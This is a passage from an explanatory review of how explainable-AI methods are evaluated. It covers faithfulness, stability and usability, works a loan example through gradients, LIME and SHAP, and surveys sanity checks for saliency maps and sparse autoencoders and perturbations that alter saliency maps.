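# How the reliability of AI explanations is evaluated: faithfulness, stability and usability

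## What an explanation is and what it can be judged by

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to explain why an AI model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Many models contain too many numbers for anyone to follow a calculation from start to finish, so researchers have built explanation methods, which are procedures for producing an account of the model that a person can understand. Such an account can be wrong, or correct but useless, and a separate body of research studies how to detect both problems.

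For example, a bank uses a machine-learning model to score loan applications out of 100 and lends to anyone who scores at least 50. One applicant owes 10,000 euros and has missed two payments. The model gives her a score of 40, so the bank turns her down. The refusal comes with an explanation that her score started at 90 and fell by 30 points because of her debt and 20 because of her missed payments.

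Nobody will find out whether the model was right about her, because she never got the loan and so had no chance to repay it. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a seminar on evaluating explanations at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, point out that lenders therefore know only part of the truth about who deserves credit. The bank may have read the 30 and the 20 off the model's own arithmetic or run a separate program afterwards to produce them, but knowing which it did wouldn't tell her whether the two numbers describe what the model did. A model that predicts repayment very well may rely on her postcode even though the bank's letter lists only her debt, and a letter can correctly explain the decision of a model that predicts badly.

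Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, held that a test should ideally assess the quality of the explanation alone, regardless of what produced it or whether the prediction was correct. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, call an explanation successful only if the prediction is accurate, the explanation matches the model and the user understands it. That is a sensible goal for a bank, but combining the three conditions makes faults harder to trace. Suppose the explanation had attributed the bank's decision mainly to the applicant's first name. The model may really mark people down for their names, or the explanation method may be wrong. A person looking at the explanation cannot tell which, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on automatic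 ways to evaluate explanations.

### Kinds of explanation

A transparent model is one simple enough for a person to read directly, such as a short list of weights or a small decision tree, so it serves as its own explanation. Any other model needs a separate step after training to produce an explanation, which is called post-hoc. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers that classify explanation methods, and this distinction was one of the few things they had in common.

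The distinction between transparent models and those that need a post-hoc explanation is less sharp than it sounds. Speith notes that a decision tree or a rule list is readable only while it is small, and that a large one may itself need a post-hoc explanation. The word "transparent" can also mislead, because someone who can see every weight in a deep neural network may still understand almost nothing about it. Most researchers accept these complications because they expect simple models to predict less well than opaque ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagrees, and argues that with enough time and expertise a readable model will work well enough for most problems, if not all.

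The other shared distinction concerns scope. A local explanation covers one output for one input, like the refused loan, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people want local explanations when they need a justification for a decision, and global ones when they are doing science or looking for bias. This distinction is separate from the first. A decision tree with thousands of branches is too large to understand as a whole, but a person can still follow the path one applicant took through it.

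Explanations also come in different forms. The applicant received a feature attribution, which gives each feature (a separate piece of the input, here debt or missed payments) a number for its influence on the output. For an image, the features are pixels, and a heatmap of their numbers is called a saliency map. A rationale picks out part of the input, such as three words of a film review, as the reason for the output, without attaching numbers.

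### What makes an explanation good

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. If the bank attributes the score to the debt, changing the debt and rerunning the model should change the score. Many tests work this way, altering what the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that no method will pass such tests in every case, because an explanation loses information by simplifying and so will misrepresent the model on some inputs. They propose that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness and find out where a method is faithful enough to use, such as on one task or on a group of similar inputs.

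There are two kinds of stability. Input stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An applicant who owes 10,100 euros and has the same payment record should get much the same reasons, and people tend to assume that an explanation also applies to similar cases. Retraining stability is how little an explanation changes when the bank retrains the model and the new version is equally accurate. If retraining stability is low, an applicant who reapplies next year with unchanged finances may get different reasons.

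Low stability can come from the model rather than the explanation method. Bove and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour can change abruptly between two similar inputs, and a faithful explanation then has to change too. Explanations can also be perfectly stable but worthless, as they would be if a bank sent every applicant the same letter.

Usability is how much an explanation helps a given person do a given task. It shows in what people do, which can differ a good deal from what they say. Stumpf and colleagues therefore list perceived and actual understanding as separate criteria, and also distinguish the trust users report from the reliance an observer can measure. One measure of reliance is the switch rate, which is how often users adopt the system's recommendation after first making a different decision themselves.

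The same explanation can be usable for one person and poor for another. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a loan applicant with a scientist who studies how proteins interact. The applicant needs a short list with no false entries, because she will act on it. The scientist can spend hours on a long list and throw out the false leads, and would mind omissions much more than false leads.

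The type of an explanation does not determine how good it is. Suppose the bank switched to a linear model that multiplies each of 300 features by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are faithful by construction because they define the calculation. But they may change from one training run to the next, and 300 weights are too many for an applicant, or a clerk with two minutes per case, to use.

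When only part of a model is readable, even the faithfulness of the explanation needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that its makers have to prove. Their example is attention, the component of a language model that sets how much each word counts at a given step. Researchers read attention weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on this. Attention weights are only one stage of a long calculation, unlike the weights of a linear model, which are its whole calculation.

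### Three methods applied to one loan

Three post-hoc methods recur throughout this literature, and the refused loan is small enough to work through all of them by hand. Let $d$ be the debt in thousands of euros and $m$ the number of missed payments, and let the bank's model be

$$f(d, m) = 90 - d - 2dm,$$

with a further 10 points off for any debt above 11,000. Each missed payment makes every thousand of debt more costly. The applicant has $d = 10$ and $m = 2$, which gives 90 − 10 − 40 = 40.

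The gradient, the oldest and simplest idea, is the list of the output's slopes at the input in question, one for each feature. Each slope is how fast the score would change if that feature changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. For debt the slope is −1 − 2*m*, or −5 points per thousand euros. For missed payments it is −2*d*, or −20 points per payment. These figures depend on the units, so a bank that counted debt in single euros would get −0.005 and might conclude that debt hardly matters. The gradient also doesn't reflect the penalty at 11,000, because the penalty has no effect on the slope at exactly 10,000.

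LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, dates from 2016 and fits a simple model around one input. The program makes up neighbours of the input, runs the real model on each, and fits a simple model (usually a linear one) to the results, with closer neighbours counting for more. The simple model's weights are the explanation. As Subhash and colleagues set it out, the method minimises a sum of two terms, which in slightly lighter notation is

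$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g).$$

Here $L$ is the error of the simple model $g$ in approximating the real model $f$, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to points near the input $x$, $\Omega$ is the complexity of $g$ (for instance, how many features it uses), and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that complexity counts against $g$. Two neighbours of the applicant, with debts of 8,000 and 12,000, score 50 and 20. Two others, with one and three missed payments, score 60 and 20. With equal weights, the best-fitting linear model has a slope of −7.5 per thousand of debt and −20 per missed payment. The debt slope is steeper than the gradient because the neighbour at 12,000 incurs the penalty. With neighbours at 9,000 and 11,000 instead, the debt slope returns to −5. The explanation therefore depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses, and because LIME normally draws neighbours at random, two runs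 on the same applicant can also differ.

SHAP, from 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score. Here the baseline is a person with no debt and no missed payments, who scores 90. Adding the applicant's debt first lowers the score by 10, and then adding her missed payments lowers it by another 40. In the opposite order, the missed payments don't change the score, because they only matter when there is debt, and the debt then lowers it by 50. Averaging over both orders gives −30 for debt and −20 for missed payments, which are the numbers in the bank's letter. They add up exactly to the 50-point difference between the baseline and the applicant's score of 40, a property called local accuracy. More features mean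 more orders to average over, and 20 features already allow more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values.

The explanation depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the bank instead compares her with a customer who owes 8,000, has never missed a payment and scores 82. The same procedure now gives −6 for debt and −36 for missed payments. The main reason for the refusal has changed from debt to missed payments, although the model, the applicant and the method are the same.

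Each of these figures is a true statement about the model, and they differ because they rest on different comparisons. Bove and colleagues likewise argue that LIME and SHAP should be expected to disagree even when both are faithful, and they add that a dishonest company could pick whichever explanation suits it. Which figure is usable depends on what its reader wants to do. An applicant who took −30 to mean that clearing her debt would gain her 30 points would be wrong, because it would gain her 50. If she wants the loan, the gradient is the most helpful figure. She is 10 points short and gains 5 points for each thousand euros she pays off, so paying off 2,000 euros would bring her to exactly the 50 she needs.

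### Tests with people and tests without

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of testing explanations by who takes part and what they do. The most demanding kind puts real users on their real task. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the experimenter counts the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how well people do using explanations that another person wrote, which is a tough standard. A cheaper kind keeps people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can do it. The volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (which measures the explanation's simulatability), or work out what would have to change to get a different output.

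The cheapest kind of evaluation involves no people. A program computes a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that studies with people should first show that the proxy tracks quality. This condition is easy to forget because user studies take time and money. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language processing, reports that researchers in that area rarely run tests on real tasks.

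Doshi-Velez and Kim's term for tests without people, "functionally-grounded", has also changed meaning. They used it for tests based on any formal proxy, and their examples are about simplicity. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* uses the term for tests of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects the model. Two papers can therefore both report a functionally-grounded evaluation when one counted features and the other deleted words to see whether the output changed.

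There is more agreement on the order of testing. Stumpf et al. and Bove et al. both want faithfulness checked technically before any user study. Developers can run this check on their own, and a study of how people use an explanation is hard to interpret if the explanation misdescribes the model.

### Faithful and plausible

Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg wrote their paper largely to discourage using this question in place of a technical check. They give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans and then produces a sentence to go with each of a model's decisions. The sentences will sound like good reasons, but nothing ties them to the model's actual reasons. They worry that a judge who sees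 a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend will find the accompanying explanation convincing and take it for a description of how the model reached its forecast.

They argue that humans should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out scoring explanations against answers that humans have marked as correct, because those answers record what the model ought to have done, and an evaluation has to work just as well when the model is wrong.

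They extend the warning to how well people perform with an explanation. In their invented example, a system highlights words in a text as the reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the highlighted words and distrust the highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though none of the highlights shows how the model reasoned. The system is usable but wholly unfaithful, so a good result in a user study is no evidence of faithfulness.

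Researchers disagree about whether plausibility should be a criterion. Dembinsky and colleagues include it because people find an explanation easier to accept and interpret when it agrees with what they know. Subhash and colleagues explicitly exclude it. They argue that a faithful but implausible explanation does its job by revealing something odd about the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further, arguing that explainers have an incentive to seek plausibility and that pursuing it raises an ethical issue. For deciding whether to rely on an explanation, the case for excluding plausibility is stronger, because a score that rewards it would penalize a method that reveals a model's use of first names.

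### Rival names and groupings

Papers use different terms for similar properties of explanations, so readers have to translate between them. Stumpf and colleagues describe a talk in which Speith reported that 160 publications had proposed nearly 250 properties, many of them synonyms or near-synonyms. Three recent attempts to organize these properties correspond roughly as follows.

| Criterion | Subhash and colleagues | Stumpf and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
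|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | faithfulness or fidelity | fidelity | fidelity |
| Input stability | robustness or sensitivity | stability | continuity |
| Retraining stability | no group of its own | outside the definition of stability | deliberately left out of "consistency" |
| Usability | left to user studies | actual understanding, reliance, team performance | left to user studies |

Some of these differences are only in vocabulary. Stumpf and colleagues avoid "faithfulness" because the word suggests belief or trust, and they mean a technical property. The lists also differ in length. Subhash and colleagues have four groups of criteria: faithfulness, robustness, complexity (the effort an explanation takes to follow) and homogeneity (for instance, whether explanations are as faithful for women as for men). Dembinsky and colleagues have seven criteria, including how many cases a method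 can explain and how fast it runs. Explanation methods are also labelled inconsistently. Speith found LIME under "surrogate model", "explanation by simplification" and "feature importance", the first two of which mean the same thing.

Other differences are more substantial, mainly whether stability is part of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, which they describe but do not endorse. The first is that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs that get similar outputs, so an explanation method with low input stability must be unfaithful. The second is that two models that always make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. The third is that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. The bank's model violates this assumption, since missed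 payments don't count against a person without debt.

Dembinsky and colleagues reject the assumption that models which make the same predictions should get the same explanations. Different models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, and a faithful method should then explain them differently. They therefore require only that a method give the same explanation when someone runs it twice on the same model and input, although several earlier taxonomies also required agreement between models trained on the same data. Their objection is sound as a point about faithfulness. But the applicant may spend a year paying off her debt because of one model's explanation and then be assessed by an equally accurate successor whose predictions depend on different factors, so stability under retraining needs to be measured separately.

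## Saliency maps that stay the same when the network is scrambled

Suppose the bank replaced every number in its scoring formula with a random one, and its letters still attributed a loss of 30 points to debt and 20 to missed payments. The letters could not be describing the formula. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to image classifiers and found that some widely used saliency maps hardly changed when they replaced a network's learned weights with random values. The test is valuable because it doesn't require knowing the correct saliency map for a photograph, which nobody does. Many researchers now run it on new explanation methods.

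### Randomising the weights

An image classifier is a stack of layers. The bottom layer reads the pixels, each layer passes its results to the next, and the top layer gives every class a score. Training sets the weights, the numbers each layer multiplies its inputs by. Adebayo and colleagues computed a saliency map for an image, replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights were left. In a separate run, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact, to find out which layers a map depends on.

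For photographs they used Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet pictures by the object they show, and randomised it in 17 blocks. They also used two small networks, one convolutional (it slides small filters across the image) and one not. They trained these on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

The study used four measures to compare pairs of maps. Two were versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by value and compares the rankings, giving 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. One version kept the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against a class, and the other dropped them. The third measure, the structural similarity index, compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. Real gradient maps compared with random noise scored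 almost exactly 0 on all four.

| Method | How it makes the map | Verdict of Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score for each pixel | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the outputs of the last convolutional layer's filters, weighted by their average slopes, into a coarse map | Pass |
| Gradient × input | Slope times the pixel's own value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes added up between a blank image and the real one, times the pixel's difference from the blank | Mixed |
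| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative values discarded at each layer | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | Fail |

The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not change on any network, however much of it was randomised. Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks had been randomised, and the correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Pixels that had counted for the class now counted against it, or the reverse, but maps are often drawn without signs, which hides this change.

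Grad-CAM passed, but that result depends partly on how similarity is measured. When compared by structural similarity on ImageNet, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

### Shuffling the labels

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network on them. A large network can memorise such labels, and theirs matched more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. If a network trained on CT scans with random diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the real diagnoses, those explanations could not be about the link between scan and diagnosis.

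The gradient, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat this time, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label. The digit also remained visible in the maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake these for maps of a working network.

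With gradient × input, this happens because the background pixels of an MNIST image are 0, which makes the product 0 everywhere outside the digit, whatever the gradients are.

### Why guided backpropagation draws edges

Most image networks use units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. To compute a gradient, a program works backwards from the class score and, at each such unit, lets the value through only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation adds a condition. If $R$ is the value arriving from the layer above and $f$ is the unit's activation, the value that continues downwards is

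$$R_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{1}[f > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\;R,$$

where each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in its brackets holds and 0 if not. Removing the negative values makes the map much cleaner.

Adebayo and colleagues traced the edges to the convolutional design itself, using a network with a single filter. A row of pixels is enough to show the idea. Let the pixels on the left have brightness 1 and those on the right brightness 5, and let the filter compute, at each position, three times the pixel minus its two neighbours. Where the row is uniform the result is positive and the unit is active. At the last dark pixel it is 3 − 1 − 5 = −3, so that unit is off. The network's output is the sum of the active units, and its slopes along the row are

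$$\ldots,\ 1,\ 1,\ 2,\ -2,\ 2,\ 1,\ 1,\ \ldots$$

The map is flat except near the boundary. Different filter weights, even untrained ones, change the map's values, but the map can still differ from its flat value only near the boundary, because the pattern of active units changes only there.

In a deep random network, positive and negative values mix at every layer, and the plain gradient looks like noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative values, which probably explains why the outline survives. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Weili Nie, Yang Zhang and Ankit Patel, who found that the method seems to recover part of the input image and, under certain conditions, gives the same result for random weights.

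An edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness without using a network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird" because it marks the bird, and a viewer who already believes the network relied on the bird will take it as confirmation. In a medical example, Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones and made guided backpropagation maps before and after replacing all its weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

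Such maps would also score very well on retraining stability, because networks from two training runs differ far less than a trained network and a random one do. The high score would reflect how little the maps depend on what the network learned.

### Objections to the test

Some of the disagreement is about how to process the maps. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that their method passes the test if the maps keep their positive and negative signs. This fits the correlations that Adebayo and colleagues had reported, and it suggests that the method's mixed result reflects how people draw the maps as much as the method itself.

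Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task may have produced the failures. An MNIST picture contains a digit and nothing else, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, and then the two maps match even if the method is perfect. ImageNet photographs, which tend to show one centred object, may have the same problem. In the language of causal inference the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the effect of the network over several tasks:

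$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability of the task given the image.

Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a random network should not produce the right map by luck. In one, they placed photographs from two groups of classes side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to identify only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both halves for a random network and for one without the extra training. The plain gradient did equally well, so they saw no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation, and they suspect that the test is too weak to separate methods.

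The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, although the experiments were designed so that the researchers knew what the maps should show. It establishes that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but it offers little reassurance to a doctor with the bone X-ray, because on that task the map was the same whether or not the network kept what it had learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with a conflict between two tests of guided backpropagation. The method does badly on the weight-randomization test, but its maps identified influential regions better than those from the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. They measured this by replacing the 30 regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies and recording how far the class score fell, across 1,000 ImageNet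 images.

One cause they identify is noise. The structural similarity index for a patch of two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, which brings the factor close to zero, and in this test low similarity is a good score. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore do about as well as possible. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so some of their success may have nothing to do with the weights.

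The other cause is that the randomisation starts from the top layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map must leave it dark before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Binder and colleagues prove that if a group of strongly active units pushes up the value of a randomly weighted unit above them, an equally large group with a tenth of the activity has about a 3% chance of pushing it up more. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, the class scores changed little, so a faithful map should also have changed little, and it did.

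They conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank methods by how much their maps change. The argument about noise is hard to answer. The one about lower layers explains less of the original result, because guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every layer was random. A method that only draws edges could also get the good score in the blurring test, because blurring the outline of the main object will probably lower the score of almost any competent classifier. A map can therefore find influential regions in a photograph without containing much information about the particular network.

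Hedström et al., in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), keep the idea but change the measurement. Their "smooth" version averages each map over many slightly altered copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise. Their "efficient" version uses no similarity measure or layer order. It randomises the whole network at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex, as measured by its entropy, which is higher for disorderly maps. They report that both versions are more reliable than the original. The efficient version assumes that a random network should produce a messier map, though this seems reasonable for photographs.

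### What a pass is worth

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. If a map does not change when the network becomes random, it cannot help anyone find faults in that network on that kind of image. A map that does change depends on the weights, but not necessarily in a useful way. For example, a program that added up all the weights and used the total to choose a pattern of static would pass. SmoothGrad passes too, although according to the textbook its map of a bird turns into a noisy edge drawing rather than plain noise.

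Researchers often infer too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a new image classifier, runs the layer-by-layer test on its maps, and infers from the low similarity that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which the test cannot show. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023) mentions that Grad-CAM passed, then reports that its maps agreed at least partly with two dermatologists' criteria for melanoma in 93.6% of ratings. All 100 images were melanomas that the network had classified correctly. Agreement with dermatologists measures plausibility, so a method can pass the test, agree with dermatologists and still highlight pixels the network did not use.

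### Readable features in untrained language models

Researchers have since applied the comparison with a random network to language models. A language model's layers represent each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and one number may respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Researchers then have a language model describe each feature (as "legal terms", for example) from the texts that activate it. They score the description by whether a language model can use it to recognise where the feature is active.

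In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of them with random weights. In many settings, automatically generated descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The gap narrowed as the models grew. When the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, the scores fell to near chance, so the procedure does not give high scores to everything.

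The score probably reflects the language itself. Many words are rare, and a random network keeps them distinguishable, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on a single word and is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in higher layers, as one would expect if those layers handled more abstract content, but in random models it did not. With guided backpropagation the explanations themselves stayed the same, whereas here the features differed and the usual scores did not show it. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may well find real learned features in trained models, but that a high average score is not enough to show this.

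Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) extended these doubts to sparse autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomising part of the explanation tool instead of the model. One part of an autoencoder determines when each feature is active, and another stores what each feature stands for. They fixed one part at random values, or kept it close to random values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for the quality of descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing what the model knows. Because half of each autoencoder could still learn, the results do not show that random features are as good as learned ones, but they do show that the scores can hardly be used to tell them apart.

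They also made artificial data from 3,200 features of their own, some much rarer than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth, which Heap and colleagues had mainly used, recovered 43%.

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counts the features whose activity affects the model's output, a measure that does change under randomization. The count was 328 for a trained autoencoder and 225 when random directions replaced what its features stood for. But it rose to 3,040 when the part that decides which features are active was random, because nearly all of them then became active, so a higher count does not mean a better explanation. On artificial data with known causes, the autoencoders recovered none of them.

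### Training a network to produce better-looking maps

With guided backpropagation, the saliency map stays the same when the network changes. The opposite can also happen, with the map changing while the network's behaviour stays the same. In explanation-guided learning, people mark the part of each training image that should matter, and training rewards the network for using that part. Often the reward depends on whether the saliency map falls inside the marked area, in the hope that the network's behaviour will change to match.

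Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this hope with pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds. They planted shortcuts, cues that predict the label in training but are unrelated to the item, such as a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture. They then tested the networks on images where the shortcut appeared at random, so relying on it no longer helped.

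Rewarding the maps raised the share of the attribution that fell on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the new images by at most 1.6 points. Training the network on images that showed only the item worked better. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and made the network rely more on the item, though its maps became only modestly more plausible. This training worked best for squares and backgrounds, which can be cut away, and less well for a tint that also covers the item. The images were small and synthetic, and real shortcuts may be harder to separate from the object.

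Faithfulness did not rise with plausibility or accuracy. Dembinsky and colleagues measured it by altering the features in the order a map ranked them and checking whether the output responded in that order. In one setting, the corner square matched the label 95% of the time, and they combined the rewards for good maps with training on altered images. The network became more accurate on the new images and relied less on the square. Its maps shifted to the clothes, but their faithfulness scores fell. Dembinsky and colleagues attribute this to training having changed the maps more than the network, which still reacted to things the maps no longer showed. Maps from a network without this training could score highly because they highlighted the square.

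## Small changes to an image that change the explanation but not the prediction

Researchers measure input stability by slightly changing the image and keeping the network fixed, whereas the randomisation test changes the network. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found that imperceptible changes to the image can shift the saliency map to a different object without changing the predicted label.

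They had in mind people such as a pathologist who takes a biopsy where the saliency map is brightest. With a second image that looks identical and gets the same diagnosis, the pathologist could end up taking the biopsy from a different place.

### Searching for the worst change

Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the small change that alters the explanation most while the label stays the same:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ \text{label}(x+\delta) = \text{label}(x).$$

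Here $I(x)$ is the explanation for image $x$, $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $D$ measures how much two explanations differ. The bound limits the change in each pixel to at most $\epsilon$, which was 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 in the main examples.

Nobody can check every image within the bound, so their program works out how to nudge each pixel to increase $D$, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this 300 times. Among the images that still get the original label, it keeps the one with the most altered explanation. It may miss images whose explanations change even more.

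The search had three versions with different aims. One reduced the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third increased the importance of a region chosen beforehand. The third version moved the map for a photograph of a trailer truck to a cloud above the truck, and the network still labelled the picture "trailer truck".

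The main experiment used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT as explanation methods. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. For comparison, they also moved every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random. They measured how similar two maps were by Spearman rank correlation and by how many of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels the maps shared.

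Random changes of size 8 brought the average overlap below 30% for all three methods. The searches reduced both measures much further without significantly changing the network's confidence. Moving the centre of mass made the most visible difference, and integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb.

The 30% figure for random changes sounds worse than it is. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) points out that counting shared top pixels penalises harmless local shifts. If every bright pixel in a map moved one place to the left, the overlap could fall sharply even though the map still marked the same object. In the paper's example photographs of flowers, the overlap after a search was between 0.04 and 0.45, yet the highlighted pixels were still on the flower. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves noticed that random changes barely altered the overall shape of the maps.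 The truck and the cloud are therefore better evidence of a real problem than the 30% figure.

Ghorbani and colleagues found the same problem beyond heatmaps, in influence functions, which explain an output by identifying the training images that affected it most. When they made changes of size 8 to 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. For one picture of a sunflower, the most influential images were sunflowers and yellow petals before the change and pink and red roses after it, although the network became more confident that the picture showed a sunflower.

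### Why the slope can change when the label does not

A label depends only on which side of a boundary the output falls. A gradient explanation depends on the slope, which can change a great deal while the output hardly moves. Take a model with one feature,

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(20x),$$

and suppose that it answers "cat" whenever $f(x)$ is above −1. At $x = 0$ the output is 0, and at $x = 0.157$ it is 0.157, so the answer is "cat" both times. But the slope is $1 + 2\cos(20x)$, which goes from 3 to −1. According to the gradient at the first point, increasing $x$ makes "cat" much more likely, and according to the gradient at the second it makes "cat" less likely. Both statements are true.

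The sine wave never adds more than 0.1 to the output, but it adds up to 2 to the slope and up to 40 to the curvature, because each differentiation multiplies its amplitude by 20. A wave with a tenth of the amplitude and ten times the frequency, $0.01\sin(200x)$, would still swing the slope between 3 and −1, but over a tenth of the distance. The model's outputs would be almost identical to those of $f(x) = x$, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

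For an image, the curvature is a table called the Hessian, $H$, which has an entry for every pair of pixels. A small change $\delta$ shifts the gradient by roughly $H\delta$. In a linear model $H$ is zero and the gradient never changes. Ghorbani and colleagues worked out the next simplest case, a weighted sum of the pixels passed through a curve $g$. The gradient for every pixel then changes by the proportion

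$$\frac{w^\top\delta\; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)},$$

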